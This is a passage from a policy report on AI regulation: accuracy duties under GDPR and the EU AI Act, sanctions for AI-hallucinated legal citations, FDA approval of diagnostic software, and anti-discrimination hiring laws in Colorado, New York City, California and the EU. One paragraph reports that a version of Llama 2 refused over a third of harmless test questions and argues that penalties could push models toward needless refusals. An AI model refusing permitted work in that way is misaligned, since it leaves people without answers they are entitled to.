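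The privacy group noyb has brought both kinds of complaint against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about him. The second, filed in Norway, concerns the false murder accusation against Arve Hjalmar Holmen. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results.

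Neither complaint has led to a known decision. The Austrian authority concluded that it was not solely responsible for the Austrian complaint, which reached a complaint-handling unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Irish regulator had also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by June 2025. noyb still listed the Austrian complaint as pending in late 2025 and Holmen's as pending in 2026.

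Enforcement elsewhere has been no more successful. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It adds that no other European regulator had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

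Correcting false personal data in a language model is difficult partly for technical reasons. A bank can correct a customer's birthday by editing one field in a database, but a language model generates the date from billions of numerical weights that also affect its other answers, so a change meant to correct one fact may disturb others. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that the weights contain no personal data, so the right to correction applies only to what the model outputs. If so, a filter on the output would be enough. noyb's demand for fine-tuning assumes that the developer has to change the model itself. ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after it began searching the web, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model.

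A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the accuracy principle, according to a 2024 report by a taskforce of European data-protection authorities. That requirement is demanding but possible to meet, because a model can abstain when asked about a private individual. The answer "I don't know when he was born" contains no inaccurate personal data. The developer would lose few useful answers, since most guesses about such facts are wrong.

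### Performance in high-risk uses

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing in European law to a general accuracy requirement for AI. It requires the developer of a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to keep performance consistent throughout the system's life. The developer must state the accuracy level and metric in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resistant as possible to errors, faults and tampering.

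The EU has postponed these duties, so no regulator has enforced them yet, but the Dutch reoffending tool OXREC shows what they could achieve. If OXREC counts as a high-risk AI system, its instructions would have to state how well it distinguishes reoffenders from other people, and probation officers could compare that figure with the claims in their internal podcast. The duty of consistent performance would also give someone a reason to check that the software still matched the published formula.

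Article 15 doesn't set a numerical accuracy requirement, however. The "appropriate" level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. For most high-risk uses, developers also assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner. A developer could therefore declare a modest level of accuracy on a convenient metric and meet it. The declaration would still help a buyer who understood the metric, and Texas obtained roughly this kind of disclosure from Pieces.

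An ordinary chatbot mostly falls outside Article 15 because the Act classifies systems by their intended use. The high-risk category covers recruitment, credit scoring, exam grading, border control, the administration of justice, and safety-critical products such as many medical devices. It does not cover answering history questions or recommending restaurants. For chatbots, the Act mainly requires that users know they are dealing with AI. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most capable models must also assess large-scale dangers, but neither duty sets an accuracy standard for everyday answers. However, an employer that sets up a chatbot to rank job applicants may take on the developer's duties, including those in Article 15.

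There is good reason to leave general chatbots out, since most prompts have no single correct answer. Three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), argue that accuracy is easy to define for an AI classifier that makes medical diagnoses but is an "incoherent" concept for a language model as a whole. Calling it incoherent goes slightly too far, because a benchmark such as AA-Omniscience measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions. But a regulator who wanted to license chatbots using such a benchmark would have to decide which questions mattered.

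### Professionals who rely on AI

A lawyer who signs a document for a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. The rule long predates generative AI and applies whichever tool she used.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury case against an airline, lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel objected more to their failure to admit the mistake than to the mistake itself. In June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

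Some judges have since required lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. A federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed such a certificate in 2023 but dropped it the next year, after many lawyers objected that existing rules already covered the problem. In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association likewise said that lawyers' ordinary duties of competence and honesty towards the court require them to check AI output, and that how much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task.

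Penalties can now be much heavier than in 2023. A New York federal judge ended a case because of an attorney's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

The best-known record of such cases, a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin, held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The total doesn't give an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, though journalists often cite it as evidence of how unreliable AI is. If there were 100,000 such filings in a quarter, 400 cases could mean that courts caught a problem in one of every 250. If there were a million, it could mean one in every 2,500.

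The count of known cases is incomplete too. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It misses fake citations that a lawyer catches before filing, and those that neither the opponent nor the judge checks. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to search. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for the United Kingdom that also includes suspected cases. It had reached 76 cases by September, according to his *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026).

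The trend is more informative than the total, though it has similar problems. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes most of the fall to better models and tools, and thinks that there are not many cases, all things considered. This is plausible, especially if lawyers' use of AI was growing over the same period. But decisions can come long after the filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case sanctioned two lawyers over a brief from the year before. Courts may also catch fewer errors as the errors become subtler. An opponent can discover within minutes that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to find that it does not support the argument.

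Measuring a tool's error rate requires asking it a known set of questions and grading every answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues did this in 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?*, using just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search legal databases before answering, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, while GPT-4 without such a search did so on 43%. These figures describe products from 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

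The numbers have become outdated faster than the method. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, which could be true in the sense that every link led to a real case, even when the answer misdescribed the case. The Pieces settlement addressed the same kind of ambiguity.

Professional duties work well in court because an opponent has a strong incentive to check the citations and a judge can punish the person who signed the filing. Few other settings have both. Even in court, the rules are less effective against people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose and may have used a chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer. Several such people appear among the earliest entries in Charlotin's database.

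### Approval before sale

In medicine, a regulator can keep a product off the market until the developer shows how often it is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this power over much of the software intended to diagnose or treat disease.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that analyses photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and indicates whether a primary-care clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist, without needing a doctor to interpret the images. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert graders (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The researchers set minimum targets in advance, requiring the software to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%.

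Among 1,000 similar patients, about 240 would have the disease. The software would find about 209 of them and miss 31. It would also send about 71 people without the disease to a specialist. The FDA accepted those errors because it could weigh them against the benefit. An unnecessary referral means an extra appointment, while many people with diabetes do not get their eyes examined at all. A regulator can make such a judgement when the product does one task, there are few possible answers, and someone can establish which is correct.

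These conditions also limit the method. A trial of this sort is slow and expensive, and it covers one question about one group of patients. Most AI devices reach the American market by a quicker route, by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. Software also changes after approval, so the FDA lets companies specify planned changes and how they will test them in advance, instead of applying again for each update. This suits a retinal scanner better than a chatbot, whose developer may replace the whole model several times a year.

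The larger gap comes from the definition of a medical device, which depends mainly on the developer's intended use. A company needs authorisation to sell software for diagnosing eye disease, but usually not to sell a general assistant, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

### Why a general ban is hard to write

In the United States, the First Amendment would be a serious obstacle to closing such gaps with a general ban on false statements by AI systems. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Xavier Alvarez had lied at a public meeting about holding the Medal of Honor, but the Court refused to treat falsity alone as a reason to remove constitutional protection. Governments can still punish falsehoods that cause a recognised harm, as in fraud, perjury and defamation. According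 to the lead opinion, allowing bans on speech based only on a general interest in truth would give government "a broad censorial power unprecedented in this Court's cases".

Courts have not settled whether this protection extends to a model's output. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that it does, because developers make editorial choices when they train a model, much as social-media companies do when they arrange posts. The Supreme Court treated the social-media companies' choices as protected expression in 2024. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, argues that some uses of AI are protected speech and others are not. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

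The groups' better argument is that a ban could violate American users' constitutional right to receive information. That right does not depend on who or what produced the information, so a ban could violate it even if a court decided that the model was not a speaker and its developer had not chosen the words.

The objection is also practical, because someone would have to decide which statements are false, and for many subjects that would be a government official. The three groups ask readers to imagine an agency announcing that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper it considers distorted must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. They add that a future commission could use the same power over what models output about vaccines or climate science. Official positions can also be wrong or out of date. American health authorities advised healthy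 members of the public against wearing masks until early April 2020, when they began recommending face coverings. A developer who feared penalties for contradicting the authorities would have trained its model to repeat the earlier advice until it changed.

A ban would also change how often models answer. Most benchmarks reward guessing, but a law that punished wrong answers and ignored refusals would reward refusing, even when the model could have answered correctly. Developers have already built models that refuse unnecessarily. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues gave models 250 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Its developers had trained it to avoid dangerous answers, not false ones, and later models are less clumsy,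 but this shows that penalizing one kind of mistake can produce another.

### What narrower duties avoid

These objections are much weaker against duties that concern claims, uses and correction. When Workado advertised 98% accuracy, the FTC had to compare that figure with a test, not decide what was true about history or medicine. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the FTC to withdraw its policy on accuracy, but they cite Workado as an example of what the agency should be doing.

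The groups also accept that courts would probably uphold some compulsory disclosure if it is factual and uncontroversial. One candidate is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user types anything. The text already exists, so publishing it would not force the developer to characterise its own values. The groups are more cautious about compulsory benchmark results, because researchers have found that many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to. They would rather use benchmarks to check claims that developers make voluntarily.

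Rules on particular uses avoid the problem in another way. The FDA needed to know how often IDx-DR missed eye disease, which expert graders could establish without settling any public controversy. The line between regulating a product and restricting speech will be harder to draw for products that give medical advice in prose, since a law limiting that advice looks more like a restriction on speech.

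A duty to correct requires someone to decide what is true, but only about one statement at a time, on evidence, and with a right of appeal. Courts already make such decisions in defamation cases. People could use the duty to remove accurate information that embarrasses them. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring the complainant to supply evidence, such as a clean criminal record, and by letting the developer keep any statement it can support.

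Narrow duties still fail to cover some serious errors. Suppose a parent asks a general chatbot at night how much paracetamol to give a small child, and the answer is twice the safe dose. The developer has advertised nothing about doses, the answer names nobody, no professional has checked it, and no one sells the chatbot as a medical device. A legislature could require developers to test general chatbots on common dosing questions, whatever purpose they state for the product. Pharmacists know the right answers, so officials would not have to rule on anything contested. But if the penalties were heavy, the easiest way to comply would be to block such questions, and the parent would get no answer even from a model that was nearly always right.

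## What have laws on biased decisions required, and why did Colorado repeal its own?

American law already prohibits an employer from rejecting a job applicant because of her age, whatever tool it uses to decide, while a parent who gets a dangerous answer about a dose may find that no specific law covers it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, sex, religion and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects disabled people. The EEOC was able to pursue iTutorGroup over its age filter without an AI statute.

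The main thing applicants lack is evidence, which the employer and the vendor hold. Most of the newer laws try to make someone inform applicants, count the results or keep records. Colorado went further and passed a law making companies responsible for preventing discrimination, but repealed it before it took effect.

### Suing the company that supplies the software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used systems from Workday, a large supplier of HR software. All of them turned him down. Once, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants on the basis of race, age and disability.

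Workday's main defence is that it hires nobody, but the federal statutes count an employer's agents as employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to its software their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. By that reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheets is not an agent, because an employer who sorts candidates in a spreadsheet still makes the choice. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

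The EEOC had supported the agency theory. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, attributes the ruling partly to the court's wish to avoid loopholes. If only employers could be liable, a supplier whose model screened people for hundreds of employers would face no claim, and each employer could argue that it had neither built nor understood the model.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, a group lawsuit that covers only people who choose to join. The EEOC had relied on its own guidance about software and adverse impact when it supported the suit, but it later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In January 2026 Workday argued that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals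 courts have taken that view, HR Dive reported. The California court had decided the opposite in 2017, but Workday contended that a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, had undermined that ruling.

The age claim survived, and in June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Commentators have sometimes overstated these rulings. An order of 6 March attracted excited coverage, but *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing) summarised its effect as "not much, carry on". No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

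The parties are now disputing whether the applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and the plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

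Workday's arguments show how hard such a claim is to prove. The case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday contends that there is "no evidence" that any of the features ever scored the great majority of the 15,000. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled one and nearly 500 had not, and applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from both groups. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

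These are one party's arguments, and the plaintiffs may have good answers. But an applicant can't know which features the employer had switched on, and nobody can compare the selection rates of older and younger people if the file doesn't record ages. A law could fix both problems in advance by requiring employers to disclose the tool and check its results, as Colorado's first act would have done.

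### The act of 2024

Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, calls it the first comprehensive AI statute in any American state. It applied to AI systems that made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in making them. Developers and deployers of such systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on age, race, sex, disability or certain other traits.

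Because a duty of reasonable care doesn't specify what a company must do, the act also listed specific duties. A court would presume that a company that fulfilled them had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general proved otherwise. An employer had to run a risk-management programme based on a recognised framework such as NIST's. Each year, and within 90 days of any major change, it had to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data and performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce that risk. An employer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. Developers had to give their customers the documentation needed to meet these duties. Most employers with fewer than 50 staff did not need the programme or the assessments, provided they did not train the system on their own data.

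Because the definition included the word "unlawful", the act did not outlaw any unequal result that was previously legal. It added an obligation to look for discrimination and guard against it before anyone complained. However, the act did not prescribe a statistical test, so a cursory assessment might have offered general assurances without reporting any selection rates.

### Why Colorado gave it up

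In his signing statement, Governor Jared Polis objected that discrimination laws usually prohibit intentional discrimination, whereas the act regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He also feared the effect on the state's technology companies and wanted a single federal law. The objection about intent is weak for hiring, where federal law has covered unintentional disparate impact for decades. It is stronger in fields such as health care or education, where that kind of liability is less established.

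A month later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's chief sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised businesses in an open letter that they would revise the act. Legislators tried to replace it in a special session in August 2025, but talks failed over how developers and deployers should share liability, so they only postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. By spring 2026, reform had stalled in two regular sessions as well as the special one, according to the National Law Review.

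Companies objected mainly to the act's cost and uncertainty. A company could complete all the paperwork and still face a claim that it had been careless, and a small business might have to assess a product whose workings only the vendor knew. Civil-rights and consumer groups had supported the act because, as Mobley's case illustrates, people seldom learn that software rejected them, and they cannot test a system when the company holds the data. Both sides were describing the same imbalance of information, which the act addressed by requiring employers to investigate, the main expense of complying.

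Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued in April 2026 to block the act, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, claimed that the act threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Weiser, whom the law firm describes as already sceptical of the act, agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to suspend the deadlines in the case. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred investigations and penalties for alleged violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

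Efforts to replace the act began before the lawsuit. Lawmakers had been trying to rewrite it since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and a working group convened by the governor drafted the replacement. The lawsuit and the approaching start date probably made it harder to put the matter off again. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one. Rodriguez also sponsored the new act, which had broad support from both parties.

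The 2024 act never applied to anyone, so it left no evidence of whether it would have reduced discrimination or what compliance would have cost. Its repeal shows that it lost political support, which is weaker evidence against this kind of law than poor results in practice would have been.

### What the new act requires

The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision made on or after 1 January 2027. The output has to be more than a trivial factor and has to affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The act excludes calculators, spell-checkers and tools that only summarise information for a human reader. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them that way,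 so it may not cover Grok.

Developers must tell deployers the tool's purpose, its known limitations and, as far as they know, the categories of data used to train it. Both must keep records for at least three years. An employer must give notice that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer and for the kinds and sources of data it used, correct factual mistakes in that data, and request a human review.

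The act is unusually specific about human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and the training to judge it, must consider the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's output. These rules are a sensible response to Wilson and colleagues' finding that people tend to follow a biased system's recommendations. But the employer only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 5,000 applicants for one vacancy could easily argue that offering it to everyone rejected would not be.

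The new act drops the preventive duties. It requires no reasonable care, risk programme or impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the act makes it somewhat easier to use. A court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to their share of the blame, so neither can rely on the other to pay the whole claim. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as intended. Contracts that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other party are void, and Holland & Knight (2026) advise clients to review their agreements with AI vendors immediately. Neither complying with the act nor having used software is a defence to a discrimination claim.

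The new act has lighter requirements for some industries. Insurers that follow the state's existing rules on algorithms already count as compliant, lenders can rely on notices they send under federal law, and most of the act does not apply to health-care providers except as employers. Unlike the old act, however, it has no exemption for small employers.

### One applicant under both acts

Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job at a Denver company with 200 employees. Software ranks the 1,000 applicants, and the recruiter opens only the top 440 applications, which don't include hers. The recruiter opens 300 of the 600 applications from people under 40 (50%) and 140 of the 400 from people 40 or older (35%). The ratio of these rates is 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule. If both rates were 50%, the recruiter would open 60 more applications from the older group. The software also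 misreads the bookkeeper's résumé, recording that her last job ended in 2019 instead of 2024.

| | 2024 act (repealed) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Individual notice that the system will be used | Notice, which may be a public posting |
| After the rejection | Main reasons, the system's contribution, the data and their sources | Within 30 days, the decision and the tool's role; further details on request |
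| Wrong date on her record | She can correct it | She can correct it |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Search for age bias | Yearly assessment of the risk | None required |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to put things right |

Under either act, she would probably have learned that software had ranked her, found the wrong date and had a chance to be reconsidered. If only federal employment law had applied, she would have received just a rejection.

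The 2024 act required the company to consider whether its tool might discriminate by age, and a competent assessment would have compared the 50% and 35% rates. The company would then have had to justify the difference, change the tool or risk a claim that it had not taken reasonable care. The applicant would not have seen the assessment, but the attorney general could have demanded it. Under the 2026 act, the company can use the tool for years without comparing the rates. A human reviewer who rereads her application may decide that she deserves an interview, but he cannot tell from it that 60 others are missing.

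The new act does give her proof that a particular tool ranked her, which Mobley's fellow plaintiffs have little of. If she sues under existing discrimination law, her lawyer will know which vendor to ask for records. But the act creates no right to sue, so she would need the time and money for an ordinary discrimination case, and she would still need the other applicants' ages.

She can also hope that the attorney general will act. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year to oversee every employer, lender, landlord and school in Colorado that uses such tools, assuming the work would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

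### The unfinished rules and the lawsuit

The act leaves much to the attorney general, who must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. He published a first draft on 11 August and an interim draft on 6 October, and held a public hearing on 26 October.

The main argument is over when a tool "materially influences" a decision. The August draft offered two alternative tests, set out in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under either, an output that narrowed the options or set a threshold would presumably count, as Fisher Phillips (2026) explain for employers. The October draft retained a presumption that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. It would also let an employer rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that the recruiter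 reviewed the application independently.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A good tool and a good recruiter will often agree, so the presumption "penalizes accuracy". The logic is correct, but the penalty is small because the presumption leads only to an explanation and a possible review. Without it, employers could assert that the human decided, which is almost impossible for an applicant to disprove.

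The Chamber also opposes a draft rule that would let applicants obtain their actual score or rank, arguing that people could use this information to work out how a proprietary model operates. The rule would be one of the most useful parts of the scheme for the bookkeeper. One score reveals little about a model, but a competitor or fraudster who gathered thousands might learn more. Other disputes concern a duty to name each source of data and a 15-day limit for listing the third parties that hold it. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned in July that ambiguities in the statute "could chill AI innovation in Colorado". EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, in asking for stronger rules.

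At the hearing, business groups pressed for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Their complaint is fair, because companies may see the final rules only weeks before they have to follow them. Weiser's department has replied that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind the department later.

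xAI's lawsuit outlived the act it attacked. The April order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) refers to the 2024 act "or any legislation that may replace or amend" it, and it froze the case until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI agreed to file that request after the attorney general finished his rules. In October the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) had warned in May that the challenge could delay the new act as well.

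*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the statement the FTC proposed in July still singled out Colorado's repealed ban on algorithmic discrimination. The new act requires no change to any output, so the complaint that Colorado compels AI systems to produce false results does not apply to it. Opponents would have to object instead to the act's compulsory notices and explanations.

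### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate, or the rate of above-median scores, for each sex and each racial and ethnic group, then divides it by the rate for the group with the highest rate. The employer must post a summary of the results online and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though anyone who sued the employer could use that ratio as evidence.

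Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may have concluded that theirs is exempt, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters glance at each application can decide for itself that it has nothing to publish. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, a situation called "null compliance". Colorado's disputed presumption would prevent some such cases, because the employer would need evidence that its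 recruiter had reached an independent view.

Enforcement has been weak. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But the city relied mostly on complaints, and few applicants know enough to complain. When the New York State Comptroller audited the programme in December 2025, the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32.

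Even a published audit can hide differences between positions, because a vendor may pool data from many employers. In the pymetrics records, for example, the figures for Black applicants looked fine overall but not for some positions. The law also leaves out age and disability, so an audit would not reveal the bias that affected the Denver bookkeeper.

### California's two sets of rules

California has two sets of rules on automated decisions, and people often confuse them. The first comes from the state's Civil Rights Council and has applied to employers with five or more staff since 1 October 2025. It interprets the state's existing law against job discrimination. An employer may not use an automated system that discriminates unlawfully, whether through disparate treatment or disparate impact. A company that uses an automated system to carry out traditional hiring functions for an employer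 counts as the employer's agent, which is close to the theory that Mobley is testing in federal court.

California's rules require no audit, but they give employers a reason to test. If an applicant sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep data from automated systems for four years. That would help in a case like Mobley's, where the evidence about individual applicants is thin, but only if the data include the relevant trait. A lawyer may still worry that a plaintiff could use a test showing bias as evidence. Under these rules, an employer that finds bias would be sensible to fix the tool and record the fix.

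The second set belongs to the state's privacy law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), California's privacy rules cover only businesses that are larger or handle a lot of personal data, and only tools that replace human decision-making. The rules do not apply if a trained person with authority to change the result actually reviews the output alongside other information. Where they do apply, they give people more protection than Colorado's act, because the business must offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a human.

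In California, an employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out in hiring if it uses the tool solely to assess whether a candidate can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer can hardly know whether its tool qualifies without testing it, so the exception gives employers a reason to test. Colorado's 2024 act would have come closer to requiring such tests, and the act that replaced it doesn't mention them.

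### The European Union's rules on data

The EU AI Act applies earlier than any of these laws, when the developer assembles the data. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, including most software for ranking job applicants, to examine their training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. OXREC, the reoffending formula that Dutch probation officers use, has weights based on data about Swedish prisoners, and under this article its developer would have to consider whether those weights suit Dutch suspects. Following the Digital Omnibus, these duties will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

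Representative data can still produce biased results if they measure the wrong thing. The American hospital software that used cost as a stand-in for sickness could have had representative records and still underestimated Black patients' needs. Article 10 also addresses this problem by requiring developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. This is the only requirement in these laws aimed directly at cases where correcting bias also improves accuracy. Like the other requirements, however, the article sets no limit on how large a gap between groups may be.

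Checking for bias conflicts with privacy law. To find out whether a tool treats ethnic minorities worse, somebody has to know who belongs to a minority, and the GDPR generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation without a specific justification. Age and sex are not restricted in this way, so an employer can compare results for older and younger applicants under the ordinary rules. For the restricted categories, the AI Act originally made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. They could use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymous data would not work. They also had to limit access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them when the work was finished.

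In 2026, the Digital Omnibus extended that permission to deployers and to developers of systems and models that are not high-risk, subject to similar safeguards. The change makes sense because some bias appears only in use. An employer's instructions can change how a language model ranks people, as Karvonen and Marks found, and the model's developer never sees the applicants. Privacy advocates can reasonably reply that each additional company holding data on people's ethnicity or health could leak or misuse it.

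Employers may also lack the data they are permitted to use. Many European employers have never asked applicants about their ethnicity, and applicants may refuse to answer. An employer could make the question voluntary, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. It could also guess ethnicity from names and addresses, but this would misclassify some people and offend others.

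## Does regulation slow beneficial innovation?

Checking a hiring tool for bias costs employers money, but critics of requiring such checks worry more that the cost will stop some tools from being built. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, has argued for more than a decade for "permissionless innovation", in which companies are free to try new technologies by default and governments mostly deal with harms as they appear. An early rule could slow useful innovation by adding fixed costs, causing delays, creating uncertainty or protecting established companies, and each of these effects needs its own evidence.

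### Costs, delay, uncertainty and incumbents

Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. If a developer had to spend €330,000 on quality controls to comply with the EU AI Act, the cost would be about 17% of annual revenue for a company that earns €2 million and less than 0.02% for one that earns €2 billion. In 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's first act, objecting to its "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups", according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*.

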